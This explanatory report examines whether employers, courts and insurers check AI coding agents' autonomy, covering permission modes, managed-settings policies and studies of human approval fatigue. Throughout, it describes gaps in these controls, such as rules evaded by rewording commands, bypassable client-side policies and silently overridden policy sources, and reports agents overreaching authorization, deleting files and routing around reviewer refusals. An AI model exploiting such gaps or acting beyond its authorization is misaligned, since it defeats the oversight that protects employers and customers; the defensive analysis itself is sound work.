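# Enterprise administrators, liability and insurance as checks on AI agent autonomy

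## Users who want fewer interruptions, and the institutions that might overrule them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, query a database or send an email, taking one action after another until it finishes the task or gets stuck. The person who set the task usually decides how closely to watch it, and people who use agents heavily tend to want them to work without asking permission. When the agent works inside a company, though, the company pays for much of what goes wrong. Courts can order the company to compensate others, and insurers may or may not reimburse it. All of these institutions have reasons to want more caution than the user does, but it is less clear whether they get it.

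Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and in the morning had three pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) ready for review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this case for Anthropic, which sells the agent, Claude Code, and so had reason to choose an example in which nothing broke. Now suppose a developer at another company does the same with an agent that can reach the customer database. While the developer is asleep, the agent mistakes a table of live customer records for old test data and deletes it. The employer, rather than the developer, would normally pay to restore the records, if a backup exists, and might also owe the customers money.

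Nuro's engineers hated "babysitting approval prompts", as Vorwerck put it, but skipping permissions entirely was too dangerous, on security and legal grounds, for the company to approve. Zhou started building a compromise, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack, but he shelved it when Anthropic shipped something similar.

Five parties have a stake in how such an agent runs. The user, often an employee, gives it the task. The administrator, a person or team, sets an organization's rules for the software its staff use. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work (here, the employer), and the vendor is the company that supplies it. An insurer may have agreed to cover some of the deployer's or vendor's losses. In a firm of three people, the user and the administrator may be the same person, so there is no separate administrator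 to overrule the user. Outsiders, such as the customers whose records vanished, are also affected, though they chose none of the settings.

### Three ways of supervising an agent

The most familiar arrangement is the permission prompt, in which the agent pauses and asks a person to approve one action. In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. This is cautious but tiring, and Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement of an alternative, that while these prompts are on, users cannot start a large task and walk away.

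Bypass mode, at the other end, lets the agent act with almost no prompts. Claude Code still prompts the user before a few actions, such as running a command that would delete certain critical folders, but the user can turn that prompt off too. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot reach anything valuable.

Automated review, in which a second model instead of a person checks each action before it runs, is a middle option between these two. Anthropic's version is auto mode. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

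OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how much automated review can reduce interruptions. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files and networks it can touch, and asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond it. The user can choose whether a person or a reviewing agent answers those requests, or can turn off approval prompts entirely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found its own way around four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person about the other three. Automated review therefore cut the interruptions from 720 to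 three, but because it left the rest to a model, the outcome depends heavily on how good the reviewer is.

Other vendors offer similar options. GitHub (2026) offers manual, assisted and "allow all" permissions for its Copilot agent. Its assisted setting is more conservative than Anthropic's because the reviewing model approves only actions it classifies as clearly safe and refers the rest to the user. The data company Snowflake also has an auto mode, but Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns customers not to treat the feature as a security boundary, because the reviewing model can be wrong.

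### How far users loosen supervision

Vendors can see which settings people choose, and the best figures come from Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits changed as they gained experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, with no manual approval of any action, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. These users did not have a second Anthropic model reviewing actions in their place, because auto mode did not launch until the following month.

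Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step, and instead watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, and it may work well for a developer sitting at a desk. It is less reassuring to whoever pays for accidents, because an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act, and an agent running overnight may have nobody watching it. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may also have a simpler explanation. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change a default that never suited them.

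When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers, it disclosed that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

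Most of those rules are broader than they look. Only 5% of Anthropic's users had allowed every shell command, but another 43% had allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so an agent with permission to run Python can do nearly anything the user can. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as equivalent in practice. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set similarly broad rules. One person's settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

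The 62% includes anyone who ever clicked "don't ask again" on a single harmless command, so it is weak evidence of how people normally work. The 25% is better evidence, but some of those sessions presumably ran in the isolated environments for which Anthropic recommends bypass mode, and the company did not report them separately. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts, so it had a strong incentive to show users avoiding them. Still, these are counts of settings, which leave less room for a flattering interpretation than most vendor statistics do.

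Evidence from outside the vendors is more limited. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used activity records from companies running Claude Code and found that in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, a person was involved for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary short turns. But Jellyfish defines a turn as the stretch between two human inputs, so a long turn is almost certain to be lightly supervised. The figure does show that long unattended runs happen at ordinary companies, and that Zhou's night at Nuro was not an isolated case.

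Users have good reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction from a user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People who knew their subject well averaged twelve actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. If many of those actions need the user's approval, the people who get the most out of an agent are also interrupted most often.

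Users still want some checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. More than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy were about limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible. A user who switches off the prompts may well be objecting only to the pointless ones.

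But the same survey gives employers a reason not to leave the matter to individual developers. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in eleven kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The remaining 70% or so is a mixture of individual quirks, unmeasured factors and noise. The sample, which came from LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, does not represent developers in general, but the supervision an agent receives seems to depend much more on who is using it than on what it is doing. The researchers also found no evidence that developers who granted more autonomy compensated with more safeguards. They tested 110 pairings of autonomy in some activity with some safeguard, and none showed a significant relationship. A company that lets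 its staff choose will therefore get uneven supervision, and the developer who supervises agents least may be the one working on the customer database.

### The counterweight claim

One response to all this is that users do not have the last word. Employers can lock the settings and courts can make them pay for harm, while insurers can charge more for recklessness. On this view, institutional buyers and risk-bearers reliably offset users' preference for uninterrupted agents. Call this the counterweight claim. It sounds like a single proposition, but it rests on five premises:

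1. Institutions can impose limits on agents that users cannot remove.
2. Institutions want more caution than users do.
3. The limits they impose prevent harm.
4. Losses fall on these institutions heavily enough to matter to them.
5. Insurers turn those losses into prices and conditions that depend on how much autonomy the agents have.

The premise that limits can be enforced has strong initial support, because vendors sell the controls. GitHub, for instance, lets an enterprise administrator block "allow all" for everyone in the company. It is unclear how well such controls work against a user determined to get around them.

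Some institutions clearly want more caution, but it isn't obvious that all of them do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a computing service for scientists whose operators require the user to confirm every workflow an agent submits, and who have not let any class of action run fully unattended. But an employer bears the losses from an accident and also benefits from faster work. According to Anthropic, developers on its business plans who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. The two groups chose their own settings, so auto mode may not explain the difference, but a manager who sees the figure is unlikely to ask for more confirmation prompts.

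Everything else here assumes that limits prevent harm. A forced approval is a prompt that the organization requires and the user cannot turn off. If users mostly click through these prompts by reflex, even a cautious employer with complete control of the settings gains very little protection. This is a concern because Anthropic puts the approval rate for prompts at 97%. In its February study, Anthropic also argued that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but it could be right.

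The two premises about money concern an institution's motive for caution. Losses create that motive, and insurance could extend it to firms that have never had an accident. If insurers ignore autonomy, so that a company pays the same premium whether its agents run in bypass mode or stop at every step, the claim holds only for firms that fear losses enough to act without pressure from insurers. If the losses fall mostly on others, even this weaker claim is doubtful.

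An offset that works "reliably" has to work at most firms, not just at a few careful banks. If, for illustration, each of the five premises held independently at 80% of firms, all five would hold together at about a third of firms (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are surely not independent, because a company with a security team is more likely to have lawyers and a good insurance broker too. That raises the share of firms where all five hold, but it also concentrates the protection in large organizations. Nearly a third of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed answered as freelancers or independents, many of whom presumably have no administrator above them.

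Commercial pressure also works against the offset, because vendors compete to interrupt people less and they set the defaults. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, with enterprise customers on a slower timetable. By December, it had made auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in the newest versions of Claude Code. An administrator who does nothing gets the vendor's default. For a stricter setting, someone has to choose it and then keep defending it to colleagues who can see other companies moving faster.

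Finally, a check on agent autonomy has to work before a loss occurs. A company that starts requiring approvals the week after an agent deletes its customer records has still lost the records. Courts act after the harm is done. An insurer can act earlier by asking about permission settings before it agrees to cover a firm, if it knows enough about agents to ask. Liability can also work in advance, but only if someone at the company expects a claim and changes a setting because of it.

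## Managed settings: what an administrator can force on an agent

On a company-controlled laptop, an administrator can impose limits on Claude Code that developers cannot remove, including a requirement that a person approve particular actions. The premise that institutions can set enforceable limits therefore holds in that case, but it is weaker for some other products and weaker still when employees use their own accounts or machines. It also depends on which limit the administrator picks, because disabling bypass mode, the obvious choice, doesn't force anyone to approve anything.

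### How a policy reaches the agent

Claude Code takes its settings from the user's own file, files kept with the project's code, and any options the user types when starting a session. Managed settings, which an organization deploys, outrank all of these. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, a guide for administrators, mentions a few exceptions, but they only allow a user or project to apply a stricter value than the organization's.

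Claude Code enforces the rules itself rather than relying on the model to follow them. When the model proposes an action, such as running a command, Claude Code checks it against the rules before carrying it out. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows. A developer therefore can't cancel a managed rule by telling the agent to ignore it.

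The policy is a short text file in JSON, a common format for settings. An administrator can type it into Anthropic's web console, and each copy of Claude Code then downloads it. Device-management software, which IT departments use to configure staff computers remotely, can also install it as an operating-system policy. A third option is to save it as `managed-settings.json` in a system folder on each machine (`/etc/claude-code/` on Linux). On Windows, Claude Code can also read a policy from a part of the registry that users can edit, but it normally does so only when no other source supplies one.

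The console applies one policy to the whole organization. A company that wants stricter rules for the team with access to customer records has to deliver them another way, for example by putting a different settings file on that team's laptops.

Claude Code checks Anthropic's server for managed settings at startup and then every hour. It checks device-management policies every 30 minutes and reloads a settings file whenever it changes. Most changes reach sessions that are already running. For instance, since version 2.1.251, a session in auto mode leaves that mode when an administrator's ban on it arrives. In earlier versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended, which could be many hours later for an overnight run.

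Some changes from the server need the developer's approval. For example, if a policy includes hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, a developer using Claude Code interactively has to approve them before they take effect. If the developer refuses, Claude Code exits.

To confirm that a policy applies, the administrator runs `/status` on one of the machines, which shows where Claude Code got its managed settings. Running `claude doctor` lists any entries that Claude Code discarded as invalid. If the settings file isn't valid JSON, even because of one misplaced comma, Claude Code reports the error but applies none of the limits in the file.

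### A sample policy, line by line

Anthropic's guide includes a sample policy that denies two kinds of file read, disables bypass mode, and ignores all permission rules except the administrator's. The version below also disables automated review and adds two forced approvals:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Read(./secrets/**)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(psql *)"],
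    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "disableAutoMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The `deny` line stops Claude Code's file tools from reading `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, and anything in the `secrets` folder. It also blocks common shell commands that name those files, but not a program that opens them itself. To block such programs, Anthropic recommends its sandbox, in which the operating system enforces the limit.

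The `ask` line requires a permission prompt before the agent pushes code to a shared repository or opens `psql`, a command-line tool for PostgreSQL databases. If the agent in the earlier example had tried to delete the customer records with `psql`, it would have had to ask first and, because the developer was asleep, wait until morning. The developer might still have approved the action without reading the prompt carefully. In sessions that cannot show a prompt, Claude Code generally denies the action.

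The next two lines remove bypass mode and auto mode from the user's choices. Setting Manual as the organization's starting mode gives an administrator much less control, because Anthropic lets users switch to auto mode afterwards.

The last line has the widest effect. It makes Claude Code ignore the permission rules in user and project files, hide the "always allow" choices in its prompts, and stop saving new rules, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. Many users have written broad rules, such as ones that let the agent start Python without asking, and these would stop working.

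Though meant to tighten supervision, the same line can loosen it for the most careful teams, because it discards the `deny` and `ask` rules that users and projects have written for themselves. If one team had forbidden its agents to touch the payment system, that ban would lapse unless the administrator copied it into the managed policy.

Even under this policy, some actions don't need a person's approval. Commands that only read files run without a prompt. The developer can still switch to a mode that automatically accepts file edits and commands that move or delete files inside the project folder. If the developer turns on the sandbox, most commands inside it need no approval. The `ask` rules for `git push` and `psql` apply in all of these cases. That is the main reason to write them, since both commands would trigger a prompt in plain Manual mode anyway.

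The `ask` rules have two weaknesses. First, hooks can answer some prompts in a person's place, so an administrator who wants a human decision should also restrict which hooks can run. Second, the rules match the text of a command, and the same program started in a different way may not match. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, the agent could write a Python script that connects to the database without using `psql`. Under the sample policy, the script would normally still trigger a prompt, because nothing in the policy allows it. If the administrator had left auto mode on, the reviewing model would decide instead.

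Claude Code checks `deny` rules first, then `ask`, then `allow`, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority. If the administrator adds an `allow` rule for all `git` commands to the sample policy, that rule lets `git commit` through because no `deny` or `ask` rule matches it. But `git push` matches the `ask` rule first, so the developer sees a prompt, even if the agent chains the push onto the end of another command. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens.

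### Disabling bypass mode does not force approvals

If the administrator keeps only the line that disables bypass mode, the developer can no longer turn off nearly every check at once. The developer can still have the agent run overnight without a permission prompt.

An `allow` rule may let an agent take a destructive action without a prompt. In Manual mode, a developer who has allowed all Python commands sees no prompt when the agent runs a Python script, even if the script deletes customer records.

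Automated review is the other obvious route, and a safer one. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad `allow` rules such as the one for Python, so the command that runs the script would go to the reviewing model. That model's default instructions are to block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and many other risky actions. But most of these blocks don't apply if the user has explicitly asked for the exact action. Narrow `allow` rules also stay in force. If a developer has allowed the command that runs the project's tests, for example, that command normally skips the reviewer, and Anthropic warns that a destructive argument added to it can also run without review. An administrator can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, though this adds some delay.

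Administrators can also give the reviewing model extra instructions in plain English. A company might tell it never to allow changes to a particular database, as either a hard or a soft ban. A hard ban has no exceptions, but developers can add exceptions to a soft ban in their personal settings. Anthropic says this combination of administrator and developer instructions is "not a hard policy boundary", and it directs administrators who want one to `deny` rules.

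An `ask` rule, by contrast, produces a prompt even in bypass mode. A company could therefore leave bypass mode available and still force approval of every `git push` that its rule matches. Disabling bypass mode does not by itself force any approvals. If the company is worried about a few dangerous actions, `ask` rules will do more than a ban on bypass mode, although there is little reason not to use both.

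Forced approvals also work alongside automated review. Anthropic suggests this for anyone who wants a person to check pushes and pull requests while auto mode handles everything else. If the employer can identify in advance the few actions that could cost it a lot of money, its employees can review only those, and the agent can keep most of the speed it would have unattended.

### What other vendors let administrators require

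Other vendors' documentation has more to offer an administrator who wants to block actions than one who wants a person to approve them.

GitHub's controls for Copilot began as simple switches and have become more detailed. GitHub (2025) let administrators turn agent mode in the code editor on or off for everyone, and left it on by default. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced a control that stops Copilot's command-line agent and the VS Code editor from automatically bypassing permission prompts. In the command-line agent, this control blocks the options that approve everything at once but not narrower ones, including one that approves all tools, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*.

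Copilot's policy reaches users in much the same way as Claude Code's. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), the policy takes precedence over the user's own settings files, and Copilot downloads it at sign-in and refreshes it every hour. The sample policy in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* also contains `deny` rules, so administrators can now block particular commands as well as whole modes.

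GitHub does force an approval at a later stage, after the agent has written its code. Workflows, the automated scripts that build and test a project, may have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default GitHub requires a person to approve them before they run on the Copilot coding agent's work. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) let the administrators of individual repositories waive this requirement. A repository's administrator may well be a developer on the team that the approvals slow down, so this check is a poor example of an institution overruling its users.

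The policy format for Snowflake's coding agent, CoCo, described in *Managed settings (organization policy)*, has lists of permitted and forbidden tools but no equivalent of an `ask` rule. The closest thing to a forced approval is a sandbox setting that makes CoCo ask before it uses a new directory. Snowflake still calls the sandbox experimental, and this setting has no effect in CoCo's desktop version.

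In other respects Snowflake is stricter than Anthropic. Once a company has installed a policy file, users can't turn on CoCo's version of bypass mode unless the administrator permits it, whereas in Claude Code the administrator has to disable it. If the policy file is malformed, CoCo falls back to restrictive settings instead of ignoring the file. An administrator can also lock CoCo's SQL tool, which queries databases, in read-only mode. This would have protected the company in the example better than any prompt, because the tool could have looked up customer records but not deleted them, whatever the user approved.

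But Snowflake contradicts itself about what happens to a tool that is missing from the permitted list. Its description of the list says the tool still runs if the policy's default is "allow", which is the standard value. Its account of how CoCo evaluates permissions says CoCo blocks the tool before checking the default. An administrator can only find out by trying it. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* sensibly recommends attempting a harmless operation that the policy should block, then checking both what ran and what the agent reports.

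Amp, another coding agent, lets administrators override any of a user's settings. Amp's *Enterprise Managed Settings* describes allowing or blocking shell commands that match a pattern, but does not mention requiring approval for them. OpenAI's Codex also has a managed settings file, `requirements.toml`. PromptArmor, a security company, offers a tool for building policies for both Codex and Claude Code. Its *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists permissions, sandboxing and network access among the things these policies control. This is good evidence that administrators can restrict Codex, but it doesn't show whether they can require approval for a specific command.

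Managed settings also matter outside software development. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs on Claude Code but has its own permission modes. A managed policy on the user's computer that forbids shell commands also applies in Cowork. Riskier office actions, though, are more likely to involve email or shared documents, which agents often reach through connectors (links to outside services). An organization can mark individual connector tools as needing approval. In sessions that receive this setting, Claude Code prompts the user on every call to the tool, even in bypass mode or when a user's rule allows it. The setting is as strong as an `ask` rule and doesn't depend on how a command is worded.

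A company can also build its own agents with Anthropic's software kit. According to Anthropic, when one of these agents calls a tool that needs the organization's approval, the call goes to a function in the company's application. Whoever writes that function decides whether a person reviews the call.

The same policy can have different effects in different products. If an administrator applies the sample policy to computers that run Cowork, the last line removes Cowork's standing permission to write to the user's chosen folders. In sessions where Cowork must ask before editing, it can't display the resulting prompt, so it blocks the write. An administrator who meant to control approvals has then stopped the agent from saving its work, at least until someone adds a rule that allows those folders.

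### Where the policy does not reach

No single delivery method covers every way of running Claude Code. A session on Anthropic's cloud servers doesn't read policies stored on the employee's laptop, so it needs settings from the web console. Cowork reads policies stored on the laptop but never downloads the ones in the console. When Cowork runs on Anthropic's machines, it has no laptop policy to read either. Some limits still apply in the cloud. For example, Claude Code's cloud sessions don't offer bypass mode. But an administrator would be wrong to assume that one channel covers everything. When GitHub (2026) extended its managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July, it similarly warned that a company's governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface".

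Administrators can easily overlook automated jobs. A company may use a developer key from Anthropic to run Claude Code every time someone changes the code. In Anthropic's systems, that key belongs to a different organization from the staff accounts, so the job never receives the policy that the administrator wrote for staff in the console. This gap matters more because nobody may be watching the job. The administrator can close it by putting a policy file on the machine that runs the job, or by giving the job a credential from the staff organization.

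Adding a second policy can accidentally disable the first. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranking source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. The web console ranks first, then device management, then files. For example, a security team might use device management to install the sample policy on every laptop. If a colleague later uses the console to publish only a welcome message for new staff, that message replaces the sample policy on every computer that downloads it. Bypass mode becomes available again, and the forced approvals no longer apply. Claude Code displays no warning, although `/status` in recent versions lists the source that it skipped.

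Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to set Claude Code to combine its sources instead, so that it applies the strictest value for settings such as the ban on bypass mode. This is safer, but administrators have to know the option exists. Companies that also use Copilot have to remember a different ranking, in which device management comes first and the server second, according to GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026).

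Delays are a smaller problem. The first time Claude Code runs on a computer, it may open a session a few seconds before the policy arrives from the server. If the download fails, it usually carries on without that policy. Later sessions start with a saved copy, so the risk is mostly limited to new installations. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start until it has downloaded the latest policy, but then a network fault could stop every developer in the company from using it. I expect many companies to prefer the small risk of a session running without the policy.

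The largest gap in managed settings is work done on accounts and devices that the company doesn't control. Anthropic describes settings from its server as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights. Device management gives stronger protection, because the operating system can stop the user from editing the policy. Developers with administrator rights on their own laptops can still change it, although the management software can keep restoring the original policy.

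Managed settings also apply only to the product that reads them. They don't cover an employee who uses a different agent or signs in to a personal account on a home computer. Copilot's bypass control covers only people who get their licenses through the enterprise. A company can require Claude Code users to sign in with a company account on its own laptops, but not on their home computers.

In that situation, the company has to limit access to the data instead of limiting the agent. Snowflake customers, for instance, can apply an account-wide setting that restricts outside agents to read-only queries when they connect through Snowflake's own servers for AI tools. The restriction applies whichever agent the employee uses and whatever its permission settings are. More generally, an agent on a personal laptop can't delete customer records if the login it uses has permission only to read them.

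## How much safety a forced approval buys

An administrator can require approval prompts but can't ensure that people read them. When prompts arrive all day, people stop only a small share of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve, and automated review appears to stop far more. A forced approval adds more safety when it is rare and the prompt explains what the action will do.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

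Anthropic reported the largest experiment on this in August 2026, when it announced auto mode's new default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

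The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Using a human reviewer alongside auto mode would have gained an employer little, because testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved. Together they stopped 943 commands, so adding the person raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

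These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the winning product. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to check carefully than a developer with access to real customer records. Some of the decline during sessions may reflect which testers got past 50 prompts, since people who get through prompts quickly may never have read them closely. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this experiment, so a high catch rate could come from refusing too much. That probably doesn't explain auto mode's score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a separate test on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

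Real developers working on their own systems could easily do two or three times as well as these testers, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode on these commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade each one on two scales. The first measured the severity of any harm, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

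Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so a company cannot use either percentage to estimate how often its own agents will do damage. Users also chose their own modes, and people who keep manual approval on may do so because they work on production systems, where mistakes are worse. The flagging could also favor auto mode. If the safety systems flag a session for an action that auto mode then blocks, that session counts as harmless and lowers auto mode's percentage.

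Some of the harm in the "manual" sessions may have come from commands that ran without a prompt, because many users had written rules allowing this. An administrator who cancels those rules might get better results from manual approval than Anthropic reported.

### Reviewers who expect trouble

People do much better in studies where dangerous requests are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of them, but players missed only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive ones. They also refused many harmless commands, such as one that clears out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time.

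*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a more controlled study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

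In both studies, more than a third of the requests were bad, so participants had constant reason to pay attention. A developer at work may go weeks without seeing a dangerous prompt. Despite its faults, Anthropic's experiment is probably closer to an ordinary working day.

Yan also tested an arrangement in which a model approved the actions it considered safe and referred the others to a person. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. But more than a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Even if a reviewing model catches every doubtful action, a company can therefore lose much of the benefit by letting the user make the final decision.

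Some evidence suggests that professional developers are careless too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said so. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. An employer can't assume that staff will read prompts carefully just because the stakes are high.

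### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the agent proposes this command. It removes temporary files in one project and destroys the source code and its history in the other, but a prompt that displays only the command looks the same in both.

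The threat of this kind that Wauters's players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which sounds routine but in the game sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time. The agent's log, just above the prompt, included the script's contents. Similar problems occur outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval to 80.

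Better approval prompts help, although they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so a conventional prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

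With conventional prompts, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. Volunteers approved the fewest, 24.2%, when the prompt explained the combined effect of the relevant steps in plain language. The improvement over the log may be due to chance, but the improvement over a conventional prompt is large. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the plain-language prompt and 16.3 with the conventional one. An employer might accept that delay for five actions a day but not for 200.

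Automated reviewers can have the same blind spot. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Code on tasks in which a command that looked harmless ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files. With Claude Code's auto mode reviewing the commands, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced auto mode's reviewer with a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, reports the changes to a reviewing model, and undoes the command if the model objects. The share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%. The tests used another company's model as auto mode's reviewer, so they don't measure the product Anthropic sells. They still suggest that seeing a command's effects matters more than being strict about its wording.

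Auto mode's 89% score therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode does worse on subtler ones. Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Nobody tested human reviewers on those tasks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

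### Fewer approvals, at better points

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The 97% could be consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions if only one in 10,000 were dangerous. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it suggests that people engage when the agent asks them about something they care about, in plain English, before the work begins.

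That doesn't make plan approval a good safety check on its own. People often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% measures how much attention they pay rather than how much harm they prevent. An agent can also carry out a good plan badly. The developer whose agent deleted the customer records would probably have approved a plan to "remove old test data", because the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong table. A prompt just before the deletion, showing that customers had used the records that day, would have been much more likely to prevent it.

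If reviewers have limited attention, asking them for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests accumulate and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of the risky actions. The paper did not test this on people, but the model fits the decline that Anthropic measured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attackers deliberately tiring reviewers with requests.

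After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. An administrator who uses the logs to turn off every prompt that people always approve could therefore be removing the ones they had stopped reading.

A forced approval is also a weak check on users because the user is normally the one who answers it. The employer can make a developer see the prompt, but the developer still decides whether to approve the action and usually wants the task finished. In Yan's study, some participants set rules in advance for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting things, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent then asked about its overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

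*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. For a few production changes a day, a company could send each approval request to a colleague on another team. The paper also proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could occasionally show staff a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did, and measure how often they catch it instead of guessing from a vendor's catch rate.

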